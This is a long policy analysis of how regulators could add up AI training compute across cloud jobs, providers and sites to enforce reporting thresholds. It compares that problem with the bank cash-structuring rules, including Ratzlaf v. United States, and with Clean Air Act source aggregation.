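7,800 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × (5.18 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The three jobs together come to

3 × (4 × 10²⁵) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

No single job reaches 10²⁶ operations, but together they do, so the algorithm flags the laboratory. The laboratory still may not have to report, because at 40 percent utilization its chips performed only 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half the threshold. Theoretical operations are an upper bound, so they help in deciding whom to question but can't prove that a laboratory has to report.

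The result also depends on when the laboratory submits its jobs. The algorithm's list contains only jobs that are running or waiting to run. If the laboratory books each job shortly before the previous one ends, the list never contains more than two jobs, which together use at most 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below the threshold. A legal version of the rule should keep finished jobs on the list for at least the 18 months that Seferis and Fist allow for a training run. This would take little extra work where providers have kept their billing records.

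The speed limit would catch the laboratory even without this correction. Seferis and Fist would set it low enough that a frontier run would take at least three or four years. For 10²⁶ FLOP over three years, it is

10²⁶ ÷ (9.47 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 1.06 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s,

or roughly 1,100 H100s at peak speed. The laboratory's cluster is about seven times as fast, so the algorithm would flag its first job immediately.

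The speed limit makes adding up successive jobs almost redundant. Any sequence that reaches 10²⁶ FLOP within three years must have an average speed above the limit. The average can't exceed the speed of the fastest job, so at least one job must be over the limit by itself. Seferis and Fist similarly say that splitting a run into successive jobs makes no difference if the provider monitors speed. Adding up jobs still matters when they run in parallel, because their speeds combine. Two jobs on 800 H100s each are below the limit individually but exceed it together.

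The drawback of a 1,100-H100 limit is that it covers a lot of ordinary work. It is about 1 percent of the cluster size at which Biden's order required a report. The start-up that rents 3,000 H100s from each of two providers for a month would exceed the limit at both, although its combined total is only about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A large weather simulation would exceed it too, and reaching one limit is enough for a job to count as potential training. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the world had AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million H100s. That is enough to run more than 14,000 jobs of 1,100 H100s at once, although many of those chips are not for rent and many jobs are smaller.

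Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections because they expect the rule to cover only the few companies that can afford frontier training. At this speed limit, however, it would also cover many that can't. A regulator could inspect fewer of them by using speed to decide which customers' successive jobs to add up, and the total to decide whom to inspect. Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 percent of a threshold. In the example, the laboratory would get the first warning early in its second job and the second at the end of that job, two months before it reached the full 1.2 × 10²⁶.

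### No trial on real records

Seferis and Fist reason from their assumptions and have not tested the algorithm on a provider's records, so nobody knows how many customers it would flag or how many of those flags would be correct. The nearest test was of a narrower task, recognizing training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) identified training jobs with 98.2 percent accuracy overall, but accuracy was lower on some disguised jobs, and no machine in the test had more than eight chips.

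Even a small error rate can produce mostly false alarms if unreported training runs are rare. Suppose providers check 1,000 large jobs, ten of which belong to such runs. With an error rate of 5 percent, they would correctly flag nine or ten of these and wrongly flag about 50 others. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that 5 percent may be too high if each alarm leads to a government report. It recommends that providers first ask customers what they are doing and look more closely at doubtful cases.

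That may be workable for a few dozen customers a year but would be much harder for thousands. This is another reason to set the speed limit higher than Seferis and Fist's reasoning implies, or to stop using it as a ground for inspection.

### One customer or several companies

The algorithm starts from a single customer identity, so its result depends on what counts as one customer. If two subsidiaries of the same parent company have separate accounts, a provider would run the algorithm once for each and never add their jobs together. Counting their jobs together would require a separate rule that treats affiliates as one customer.

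Identity checks would help with part of this. Egan and Heim propose that providers identify the beneficial owners of large customers, the people who ultimately control a company or own at least 25 percent of it. They also expect providers to detect one entity posing as several customers, which many probably do already to enforce their terms of service. But this would not catch two subsidiaries that openly use their own names. Even if the provider knows that they have the same parent, it may have no instruction to add their compute together.

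A US export rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 regulates cloud computing partly by who owns the customer. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China or other listed places. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Operators of affected data centers will need to find out who owns their customers, and they could use the same information to count affiliates' jobs together.

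Checking for common control would not link two unrelated companies that work on one model. The data exchanged between their jobs could link them, but the algorithm only compares jobs on one customer's list. To find joint projects, a regulator would have to look for data exchanges among all customers' large jobs. That would bring the rule closer to the MIRI treaty.

### Sharing information among competitors

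A provider can add up a customer's jobs in its own data centers fairly easily, since it has all the records. But each of the start-up's two providers has the records for only its own half of the run. *Governing Through the Cloud* identifies adding up jobs across providers as one of the main technical challenges and suggests that providers exchange information in a form that protects customers' secrets.

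It also argues that high thresholds make splitting across providers difficult. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much training compute as the last. If the threshold is just above current models, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each provider's share of the next model's training below it. With fewer than ten capable providers, at least one would have a share above the threshold and could report it without knowing about the others.

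This argument works well for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, but a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP can be split between just two providers. The argument also requires a threshold that rises as the largest models grow. Figures in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* imply that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The 10²⁶ threshold was already below the largest runs in 2025, and for runs that large a regulator can't count on any one provider to see enough.

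American antitrust law may restrict cloud providers from exchanging customer information, because they are competitors. Egan and Heim suggest that Congress could protect such exchanges by statute, or that the antitrust authorities could publish guidance. As a precedent, they cite a statement by the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission that a well-designed system for sharing information about cybersecurity threats would be unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

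Egan and Heim mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that would let two cloud providers find the customers they share without disclosing the rest of their customer lists. Many of these customers would have ordinary reasons to use both providers, and someone would still have to add up each customer's compute across the two.

A central regulator seems better suited to combining providers' records. Each provider could report its large jobs to the regulator, which would calculate the totals without showing one company another's customers. Seferis and Fist allow for this arrangement and suggest replacing legal names with identifiers. For the regulator to match the records, all providers would have to use the same identifier for each customer, and preferably one for its parent company too. Matching is harder when providers are in different countries, because privacy law may restrict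 what they can send abroad and a customer could move work to a country that requires no reports.

### Lawful training across several sites

Seferis and Fist argue that a training job should normally exchange no data with the outside world, so they treat one that does as suspicious. *Governing Through the Cloud* similarly expected large training runs in 2024 to have little contact with outside networks. But some of the best-known models don't fit this description:

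- Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centers, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article from 2025.
- Google also used more than one data center for Gemini 1.5, and OpenAI did the same for GPT-4.5. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, note that the distances between the sites are not public.
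- For Gemini 2.5, Google divided the work among nearby data center buildings, according to Epoch AI.

Other companies are preparing to train models over longer distances. Nvidia has tested training across two data centers 1,000 km apart. Microsoft plans to connect large AI data centers in different regions so it can train models across them, and its Fairwater site in Wisconsin may join that network.

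A study by Sevilla and Troynikov, published through Epoch AI, shows why a company might divide a training run. They looked for gas power plants in the eastern United States with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, then calculated whether data centers beside them could train one model. The network connecting the 23 sites would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. Splitting a 100-day run across the sites would lengthen it by at most five days. The sites would have to synchronize about every five seconds, so data would flow between them almost constantly.

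The study is a calculation, and the companies might not get permission for every site or cable. The study also concludes that companies would prefer a single campus wherever they can get enough power, because a network of sites is harder to build and run. Even so, the low cost suggests that multi-site training could become routine once local power grids can't support the next increase in size.

An aggregation rule isn't needed to catch a run this large, since each site would perform roughly 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP on average, 20 times the 10²⁶ threshold. Treating outside data exchange as suspicious matters more for a smaller company that trains across two rented sites because neither has enough chips. Its data traffic is a good reason to add the two jobs together, since they are one run, but poor evidence that the company is hiding something.

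The algorithm can keep the data-exchange step without this suspicion. It already uses customers' declarations about individual jobs, and providers could also ask customers which other jobs belong to the same run. The regulator would add up the compute of the declared jobs and compare the total with the threshold. An inspector could then focus on jobs that exchange large amounts of data but nobody has declared as connected.

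### Why less frequent synchronization weakens detection

New training methods let each site work alone for longer before it synchronizes with the others. According to Kryś and colleagues, sites using some of these methods synchronize up to 500 times less often. In INTELLECT-1, a public project, machines in different parts of the world trained a model with 10 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns) and synchronized once every 38 minutes.

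This makes it harder to find parallel jobs from their traffic. Less data passes between the sites, so two jobs are more likely to stay below the traffic level at which they would be counted together. The sites also exchange data less often, which leaves a weaker pattern in the records. Kryś and colleagues think providers might still detect a connection from the amount of data and the network addresses at each end, but expect this to be difficult unless providers share information. They judge that work on identity checks and monitoring is too slow to deal with the risk. They don't know how likely developers are to split runs this way, but say it has become much more feasible.

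Seferis and Fist anticipated part of this objection. They calculate that training a frontier model would still involve exchanging a large, detectable amount of data after a thousandfold reduction, and they note that the experiments available to them used models with at most a billion parameters. The second point is now weaker, because Epoch AI reported that by December 2025 one group was training a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet.

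The argument about volume is stronger, but it depends on how much data exchange is reduced. Seferis and Fist name training with almost no data exchange as the one case in which their method fails, especially if the customer can also divide the run into many small jobs. They suggest that regulators might then need evidence from hardware attestation. The algorithm adds up successive jobs regardless of data exchange, so reducing the exchange doesn't affect that total.

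Changes in training also favor separate sites. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Different sites can generate these attempts while exchanging much less data than in earlier stages of training. Developers now have ordinary engineering reasons to divide this work, and the reduced traffic between sites is a weaker sign of a divided run, even when no one is trying to avoid a rule.

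### A short list of owners, or a failing threshold

Some researchers think monitoring will remain manageable because few companies own enough chips. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute regulation, told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own data centers that could supply a frontier run, even one split across several sites. Governments could track these companies' chip purchases, and the cloud providers among them already know which customers rent large amounts of compute. Long fiber-optic links would also require construction that is hard to hide.

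Figures on training over the internet support this view for the largest models. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that such runs used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest conventional ones. Their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training, but Epoch AI thought they were unlikely to catch up this decade. The largest active network it found ran at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and would take about three and a half years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP.

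The opposing view is that compute thresholds are already failing. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a newsletter article from late 2024, argues that anyone who wants to avoid customer checks can use the published threshold to decide how small to make each part of a training run. Ansari reports Mueller's broader argument that AI compute is ordinary distributed computing, so governments would need to control all such computing to govern it. Ansari considers this the strongest skeptical position and accepts that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade. Rahman also finds a gap in enforcement, but thinks chip registries, combined with inspections and other measures, could close it.

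Hyperdimensional's objection is convincing against a rule that checks each data center or provider separately, but weaker against one that adds a customer's jobs together, because the smaller parts would still count toward the same total. Adding them together requires someone to receive all the records, which is the condition governments have done least to meet.

Several of the companies on the short list are both the provider and the developer. Google trains Gemini on its own machines, so no independent company has records that a regulator could compare with Google's report. Other developers have close financial ties to their providers, as OpenAI has with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that both sides may then have a reason to report falsely, and suggests direct inspections and whistleblower programs for such cases. The algorithm would add the jobs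 correctly only if the company supplied a complete list.

A lower threshold also means a regulator needs records from more companies. A 100-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the MIRI treaty, takes only about 290 H100s at 40 percent utilization, so a regulator enforcing that limit would need records from many small cloud companies as well as the dozen large owners.

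## Cash transaction reports and the crime of structuring

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and its regulations require American banks to send the Treasury a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash. Splitting the cash into smaller amounts to avoid the report is called structuring, and it is a crime. An aggregation rule also requires banks to add certain transactions together when they apply the threshold.

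Congress allowed the Treasury to require reports from anyone who takes part in a cash transaction, but the Treasury required them only from financial institutions. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg noted this in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the leading case on structuring. A report is not an accusation, and the customer can still make the deposit.

### The threshold in 2026

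The reporting threshold was still $10,000 in August 2026, according to *Aggregation*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Treasury chose the figure about five decades ago and has never adjusted it for inflation. It would be close to $80,000 in today's money, so banks now report many transactions that would once have been too small. Representative Barry Loudermilk calls the threshold outdated for this reason in his office's *Rep. Loudermilk on Committee Advancing Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026). The House bill he sponsored to raise it passed the House Financial Services Committee in January 2026.

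A Senate bill, the STREAMLINE Act, would raise the threshold to $30,000 and require the Treasury to adjust it for inflation every five years, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025). The Treasury could also raise the threshold without Congress, because its own regulations set it. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was working on an increase that would take into account how long a bank had known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

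Near the Mexican border, the government has instead lowered the reporting threshold for some businesses. Blankenship (2026), in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*, describes an order that makes certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico report cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000. These businesses include check cashers and money transmitters. The lower threshold makes splitting much more laborious. Someone with $19,000 can stay below the main threshold with two transactions, but would need at least 20 to keep each below $1,000. The structuring law prohibits evading such temporary orders as well as the main rule.

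### Adding up one day's cash

The aggregation rule treats a bank and all its domestic branches as one institution. The bank must count several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank totals cash in and cash out separately, so a customer who deposits $6,000 and withdraws $5,000 on the same day has not reached the threshold.

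Suppose a man sells a boat for $19,000 in cash and deposits $9,500 at each of two branches of his bank on the same day. Neither deposit exceeds $10,000, but the branches belong to one institution, and the bank can see that both deposits are his because they go into his account. It must report $19,000 in cash, even if he used two branches only because the first was about to close.

A customer who splits up cash to avoid a report commits the crime of structuring, even if the bank files a report anyway, because the law covers attempts.

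Now suppose he makes the same deposits on Tuesday and Wednesday. The aggregation rule no longer applies, so the bank does not have to file a currency transaction report. He has still broken the structuring law if he waited a day to avoid the report, but not if he waited because the buyer paid in two installments. The bank's records could be identical in both cases, so a prosecutor would need other evidence of his purpose, such as a message to the buyer or a question he asked a teller.

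The rule also treats weekend deposits as if the bank had received them on the next business day, so $9,500 on Saturday and $9,500 on Monday count as $19,000 on Monday. If a customer instead used two unrelated banks on the same day, neither would have to add the other's deposit to its own, but the structuring law would still apply because it covers transactions with "one or more" financial institutions.

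A longer counting period would make the aggregation rule harder to avoid, but it would produce many more reports about ordinary businesses. A shop that deposits $2,000 in cash six days a week stays below the daily threshold. If the rule counted weekly totals, the shop's bank would have to report $12,000 every week. The one-day period keeps most such shops out of the reports and leaves slower splitting to the criminal law, which can cover any period because it depends on why the person split the deposits.

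### By one person, or for one person

A bank must add transactions together if the same person made them, even for different account holders. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the reports, gives the example of a worker who deposits $5,000 into his own account and, later that day, $6,000 into his employer's (*Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership*, 2012). If the bank knows he made both deposits, it must report $11,000 and identify both the worker and his employer as the parties he acted for.

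The harder question is whether two companies with the same owner count as one person. FinCEN considered this in *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2001), a ruling about a man with three businesses that sold and serviced cash machines. The businesses had separate tax numbers and accounts, but he regularly used money from one business's account to pay the other businesses' expenses. Banks then asked what to do in less obvious cases.

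The answer in the 2012 guidance is a presumption that a bank can set aside. Banks should start by treating separately incorporated companies as independent, and should not add their cash together just because they have the same owner. But the facts may show that the companies don't really operate independently. FinCEN's examples of such facts are:

- The companies have the same employees and the same address.
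- One company's account repeatedly pays another's expenses.
- The business accounts repeatedly pay the owner's personal expenses.

FinCEN then describes two companies that have the same owner and address and continually mix their money. On the same day, an employee of one deposits $6,000 and an employee of the other deposits $5,000. The bank has already decided that the companies are not independent, so it reports a deposit of $11,000 and lists both companies. If it had found them independent, it would not have reported either deposit.

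FinCEN sets no fixed number of warning signs for deciding whether companies under common ownership are independent. The bank decides from all the facts, using information it obtains in the ordinary course of business. It doesn't have to investigate every owner's other companies, which limits the work the rule requires, but two banks could classify the same pair of companies differently. Once a bank decides that companies are not independent, it adds their transactions together from then on.

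In a 2018 FAQ quoted in Bankers Compliance's *CTRs*, FinCEN repeated that banks should presume businesses with a common owner are separate unless the banks have "an affirmative reason to believe otherwise". Common ownership therefore matters much less here than in the Sanders moratorium bill, which treats neighboring sites as one whenever they are under common control.

The presumption can leave large amounts of cash unreported. An owner with ten independent restaurants, each its own company, could deposit $9,500 for each on the same day. The bank would receive $95,000 and report nothing, provided a different employee made each deposit. If each restaurant had earned its $9,500, the division would not be artificial. But if the owner had moved cash among the restaurants to keep every deposit below $10,000, the structuring law could apply even though the companies were separate.

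### Why Congress made structuring a crime

For the first 16 years of the Bank Secrecy Act, no provision specifically banned structuring. Prosecutors instead used general laws against concealing facts from the government and causing others to commit offenses. Some appeals courts accepted this, but others ruled that customers had no duty to avoid splitting their transactions, or that the general laws covered only certain kinds of splitting.

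In 1986, Congress therefore banned structuring directly. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* applies to anyone who acts "for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements". A Senate report from that year gives the example of a person who turns $18,000 in cash into two $9,000 cashier's checks (checks that a bank sells and guarantees). Buying them at two banks or on two days would be an offense only if the person meant to prevent a report. Splitting $2,000 into four $500 transactions would not be an offense, because the total was never reportable.

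The ban left unclear how much a person had to know to be guilty. A customer might know that banks report large cash deposits and try to avoid a report, without knowing that avoiding one is a crime. The Supreme Court considered that question eight years later.

### Ratzlaf v. United States

On October 20, 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack at the High Sierra Casino in Reno, Nevada. The casino gave him a week to pay, and he came back on the last day with $100,000 in cash. An official told him that the casino had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could take a cashier's check for any amount without a report. The casino lent him a limousine and sent an employee with him to nearby banks.

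The banks told Ratzlaf that they had to report large cash transactions too. He then bought eight checks for $9,500 each, every one from a different bank, and used them to pay $76,000 of his debt. At some banks, he and his wife had tried to buy one check each, but they canceled when the staff said they would have to file a report. A single bank could see that the couple's two checks belonged together, but none of the eight banks that sold him one check could see the other seven.

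The trial judge told the jury that the government had to prove that Ratzlaf knew about the banks' duty to report and tried to evade it, but not that he knew structuring was illegal. The jury convicted him, and he received a fine and a prison sentence. An appeals court upheld the conviction. According to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033 Structuring*, until 1993 appeals courts had agreed that the government did not have to prove a defendant knew structuring was illegal. That year, one held that a defendant must know of the legal duty or recklessly disregard it.

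In January 1994, the Supreme Court reversed Ratzlaf's conviction by five votes to four. The ban on structuring already required a purpose of evading reports, and a separate section set criminal penalties only for a person "willfully violating" the ban. Ginsburg, writing for the majority, reasoned that "willfully" would add nothing if the purpose of evading reports were enough for a conviction. She refused to treat a word that helps define a crime as meaningless, so she concluded that the government had to prove Ratzlaf knew structuring was unlawful.

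The government argued that nobody structures cash innocently, so a person who does it must know it is wrong. Ginsburg answered with the example of a small-business owner who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week instead of a larger sum once a week. The owner hopes to reduce the chance of a tax audit, because the tax authorities can see the banks' reports. Other people might fear that a report would attract burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. Ginsburg also pointed out that people often split transactions lawfully. Many taxpayers at the time gave $10,000 on December 31 and another $10,000 the next day to stay within the yearly limit for unreported gifts.

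Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, relied on the general rule that ignorance of the law is no defense. He argued that a person who knows about the reports and deliberately prevents one from being filed has already acted willfully. On this reading, the word "willfully" still had a use, because the same penalty section covered other reporting duties whose wording did not mention intent.

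Blackmun also explained why the two kinds of knowledge were easy to confuse. A bank that deliberately fails to file a report it knows is required also knows that it is breaking the law, but a customer, who has no report to file, can know about the bank's duty without knowing that the law restricts his own behavior. Blackmun considered knowledge of the bank's duty enough. He rejected the comparison with gifts because Congress had chosen to prohibit structuring, and because a person who avoids a cash report deprives the government of all the information it would have contained.

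Blackmun predicted that prosecutors would find it "difficult or impossible in most cases" to prove that a defendant knew structuring was illegal. Ginsburg replied that juries could infer this from a defendant's conduct, as they did for other offenses under the same Act.

In September 1994, Congress removed the word "willfully" from the penalty for structuring by giving the crime its own clause in a wider banking law. The clause, printed in FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, applies to "whoever violates this section". The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person was also breaking another federal law or if the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. Prosecutors must still prove that a defendant knew about the reporting duty and meant to evade it, but they don't have to prove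 that the defendant knew structuring was a crime.

The amendment restored the rule that the trial judge had given Ratzlaf's jury. It also meant that the business owner in Ginsburg's example could again face prosecution. The government had accepted at oral argument that the owner would be guilty on its reading of the law. Blackmun doubted this, because an owner with genuine reasons for frequent deposits has not split them artificially. But Ginsburg's owner divided her cash to keep information from the tax authorities, which is hard to distinguish from evading a report.

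### Suspicious activity reports

A bank can often see a pattern of deposits that doesn't show up in the one-day total. If it has reason to suspect that the customer is structuring, it must file a separate form called a suspicious activity report. Banks also file these reports when they suspect that money comes from a crime or that a transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. The duty begins at $2,000 or $5,000, according to The Washington Times (2025). The higher threshold applies to banks and the lower one generally to money services businesses.

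A bank can add related transactions together to reach this lower threshold, even if they take place on different days. In the boat example, the deposits on Tuesday and Wednesday would not trigger a currency transaction report. But if the seller had asked a teller how to avoid one, the bank would have good reason to file a suspicious activity report on the $19,000. The bank must not tell him about that report.

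A computer can produce a currency transaction report by adding up a customer's cash for the day. A suspicious activity report requires judgment about why the customer brought the cash, because most customers who repeatedly deposit slightly less than $10,000 may just earn that much. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators confirmed that a bank does not have to file a suspicious activity report over a series of deposits near the threshold unless it has some reason to suspect evasion.

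FinCEN acknowledged in a 2026 proposal that a financial institution cannot detect and report every potentially illicit transaction, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. Under the proposal, banks with a properly established anti-money-laundering program would generally face significant action only for significant or systemic failures. A bank that feared punishment for every missed case would have a strong reason to report any unusual deposit. Investigators would then have more reports to read, and a smaller share of them would be useful.

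The STREAMLINE Act would also raise the thresholds for suspicious activity reports, from $2,000 to $3,000 and from $5,000 to $10,000. Banks would still have a wide range in which to report suspected splitting, from $10,000 up to the proposed $30,000 threshold for ordinary cash reports, compared with $5,000 to $10,000 today. But they would no longer have to report suspicious patterns that total between $5,000 and $10,000.

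### Cash seized from lawful businesses

The government can take structured money through civil forfeiture, a case against the property, without charging the owner with a crime. Ginsburg noted in 1994 that Congress had allowed forfeiture for structuring without requiring willfulness, so the Ratzlaf decision, which briefly protected people from prison, did not stop the government from taking their money.

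The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used this power against many small businesses that handled a lot of cash. In 2012, it seized about $63,000 from Randy Sowers, a Maryland dairy farmer who sold milk at farmers' markets and had kept his deposits below $10,000. The government kept $29,500 in a settlement and did not return it until 2016. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that represented several of the business owners, calculated that the IRS seized $242 million in more than 2,500 structuring cases between 2005 and 2012. In at least a third of them, the agency alleged no crime apart from splitting the cash.

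The Institute for Justice was campaigning to change the law, but the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, a government watchdog, later supported its main criticism. In 2017, the watchdog examined a sample of 278 IRS structuring cases and found that the money came from lawful sources in 91 percent of them. This suggests that a law passed to fight money laundering was often used to take money people had earned honestly, though some of these owners may still have been guilty of structuring, which is a crime even when the money is lawful.

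The IRS announced in October 2014 that it would stop seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. The Justice Department adopted similar limits in 2015. Under the Taxpayer First Act of 2019, the IRS may seize property for structuring only if the property came from an illegal source or the owner split the cash to conceal another crime. Owners can also get a prompt court hearing.

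These reforms restrict seizures but do not change the criminal offense, so a person can still commit structuring by splitting up honestly earned cash to avoid a report. Prosecutions appear to be rare. TRAC's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, a page from a project that collects federal enforcement data, listed four convictions as of July for the unfinished 2026 fiscal year.

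The seizures show how an anti-avoidance clause can become much harsher than the duty it protects. Owners had to let a bank file a form about a lawful deposit, and if they avoided the form they could lose the whole deposit. A purpose test did little to prevent this, because many of the owners had meant to avoid the paperwork. The reforms worked by adding a test of where the money came from and what the owner was hiding.

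### Why the system needs banks

The aggregation rule applies only to transactions that a financial institution knows about. In *Currency Transaction Reporting*, FinCEN considered a licensed business that dealt with customers through agents. Two agents each handled a transaction for the same person, and neither knew about the other's. The business knew about both, so it had to add them together and file a report. If the business had known about neither transaction, and each agent only about its own, the business could have argued from the rule's wording that it had no duty to do so.

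In 1987, a court upheld the conviction of the Bank of New England for failing to report a customer's withdrawals. The court treated the bank as knowing everything its employees knew through their work, even if no single employee knew all of it. A bank therefore can't avoid its duty to report by keeping each branch's records separate. The same principle would not cover two unrelated banks, because neither is responsible for what the other's employees know.

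Banks also have to verify their customers' identities. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) required them to record the document they used, such as a driver's license, and prohibited them from writing only "known customer" on the report. Without reliable identities, a bank could see every transaction and still fail to link those made by the same person. The Supreme Court described an earlier case in which a man allegedly used several names, some of them false, to buy about 21 cashier's checks, each for less than $10,000, worth about $185,200 in total.

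Finally, the business that must report usually has little to gain when a customer splits a transaction. The boat seller may want to keep his $19,000 out of the Treasury's records, but his bank risks a penalty if it helps him. The bank may still help if it values his business more than it fears the penalty. A cloud provider could similarly report on customers who rent chips.

FinCEN receives the reports from all banks, so it can sometimes find connections that no single bank could see. If two banks each file a suspicious activity report about the same person, an investigator can combine them. But if the boat seller deposits $9,500 at each of two banks and behaves normally, neither bank has a reason to suspect him, so neither files a report and FinCEN has no reports to combine.

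## When nearby emission units count as one source under the Clean Air Act

The Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution, regulates large sources of pollution more strictly than small ones, so regulators have to decide whether a group of boilers, engines or gas wells is one large source or several small ones. Under rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), they add units together if they belong to the same industrial grouping, are on contiguous or adjacent properties, and are under common control. Because this rule covers equipment, it is a closer model for computing clusters than the rules under which banks add up cash by customer and by day. The Sanders moratorium bill uses similar wording to the EPA rule.

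### What an operator gains by staying small

A source is "major" if its emissions reach a threshold, which varies by program and area. For operating permits under Title V of the Act, the threshold is usually 100 tons a year of any one pollutant. The permit sets out a plant's emission limits, monitoring duties and compliance schedule, and a company official must certify that the plant complies.

New Source Review, the permit program for construction, can cost an operator much more. A company needs one of these permits before it builds a major source or changes one in a way that significantly increases emissions. Williams Mullen, a law firm, notes that a plant may have to install expensive pollution controls because regulators count a neighbor's emissions with its own. In areas that don't meet national air quality standards, the controls must reach the lowest achievable emission rate and the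 operator must offset the new emissions, according to the California Attorney General. Minor sources avoid these requirements and get their permits faster. Rives (2026) reported for S&P Global, in *Air permits for data centers heated topic ahead of EPA rule revision*, that data centers and their power suppliers often rely on minor permits.

The thresholds apply to what a source could emit in a year, even if it actually emits less. For emergency generators, EPA's default assumption is 500 hours of operation. Suppose a data center has 12 diesel generators that each emit 40 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour. Each one counts as

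40 × 500 = 20,000 pounds, or 10 tons a year.

Together, the twelve engines count as 120 tons, so the site is a major source. If a regulator treated them as two separate groups of six, each group would count as 60 tons and would be a minor source, although the engines could still emit 120 tons in total.

The operator could also accept a permit that limits each generator to 400 hours. The total would then be 96 tons, and the site would be a minor source without being split. *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* (2025), a guide from the law firm Gibson Dunn, explains that this is lawful if the government can enforce the limit in practice. Unlike splitting, which only changes how regulators count the pollution, such a limit reduces how much the site may emit.

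### Alabama Power and the 1980 rules

The Act defines a stationary source as a building, structure, facility or installation. That leaves it unclear whether a factory with ten chimneys is one source or ten. In *Alabama Power Company v. Costle* (1979), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed an earlier EPA definition. It told EPA to write a definition under which a whole plant could count as one source, and suggested considering proximity and ownership. But EPA could not combine units that didn't fit any of the Act's four terms, even if they were next to each other and had the same owner. Companies also had to be able to tell in advance how EPA would classify them.

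*Interpreting "Adjacent" for New Source Review and Title V Source Determinations* (Idsal, 2019), a memorandum by the acting head of EPA's air office, explains how EPA chose its new definition in 1980. EPA wanted the result to approximate a "common sense notion of a plant". Proximity and ownership alone would have grouped many activities that people ordinarily regard as separate, so the agency looked for a third condition. It considered asking whether the activities were functionally related, but expected that question to require too many detailed and subjective analyses, and used industrial codes instead.

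The resulting test has three conditions:

- **Same industrial grouping.** The activities have the same two-digit code in the Standard Industrial Classification (SIC), a government list of types of business.
- **Contiguous or adjacent properties.** Contiguous properties touch. The meaning of "adjacent" later became the subject of a long dispute.
- **Common control.** The same person, or persons under common control, control the activities.

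Emission units count as one source only if they belong to the same industry group, sit on contiguous or adjacent properties, and are under common control. A brickworks and a dairy on neighboring plots are separate sources even if one family owns both, because they are in different industry groups. Two brickworks with the same owner are separate sources if they are 50 miles apart.

EPA declined to set a maximum distance in 1980 and left each case to the permitting authority. But it said it did not intend to combine activities many miles apart just because they were on the same pipeline or power line.

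### Support facilities

A factory and the power plant that serves it usually have different industrial codes. If EPA went by those codes alone, the two would count as separate sources even when one company owned both on a single plot. The 1980 rules prevent this by giving a support facility, meaning one that mainly serves another, the code of the facility it serves. A car factory's boiler house therefore counts as part of car manufacturing.

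The exception could apply to gas-fired power plants built for data centers. *Acid Rain Program and "Islanded" Power Generation Facilities* (2026), a letter from Earthjustice and the Natural Resources Defense Council, discusses a planned plant of about 500 MW that would supply only the data center next door. The two environmental groups argue that the plant would be a support facility, so the difference in codes would not prevent it and the data center from counting as one source.

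The other two conditions must also be met. The data center in the example belongs to a third party, and EPA no longer presumes common control from a support relationship. In a 2011 order, the agency considered support relationships only under the industrial grouping condition, but as late as January 2012 it still relied on them to find common control. It changed its position in 2018. A power plant that exists solely to serve its neighbor and shares a fence with it could therefore now be a separate source.

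### Summit Petroleum and its scattered wells

Summit Petroleum owned a plant in Rosebush, Michigan, that removed hydrogen sulfide from natural gas. About 100 wells supplied the plant through Summit's underground pipelines. The wells were spread over about 43 square miles, from 500 feet to eight miles from the plant, and Summit did not own the land between them.

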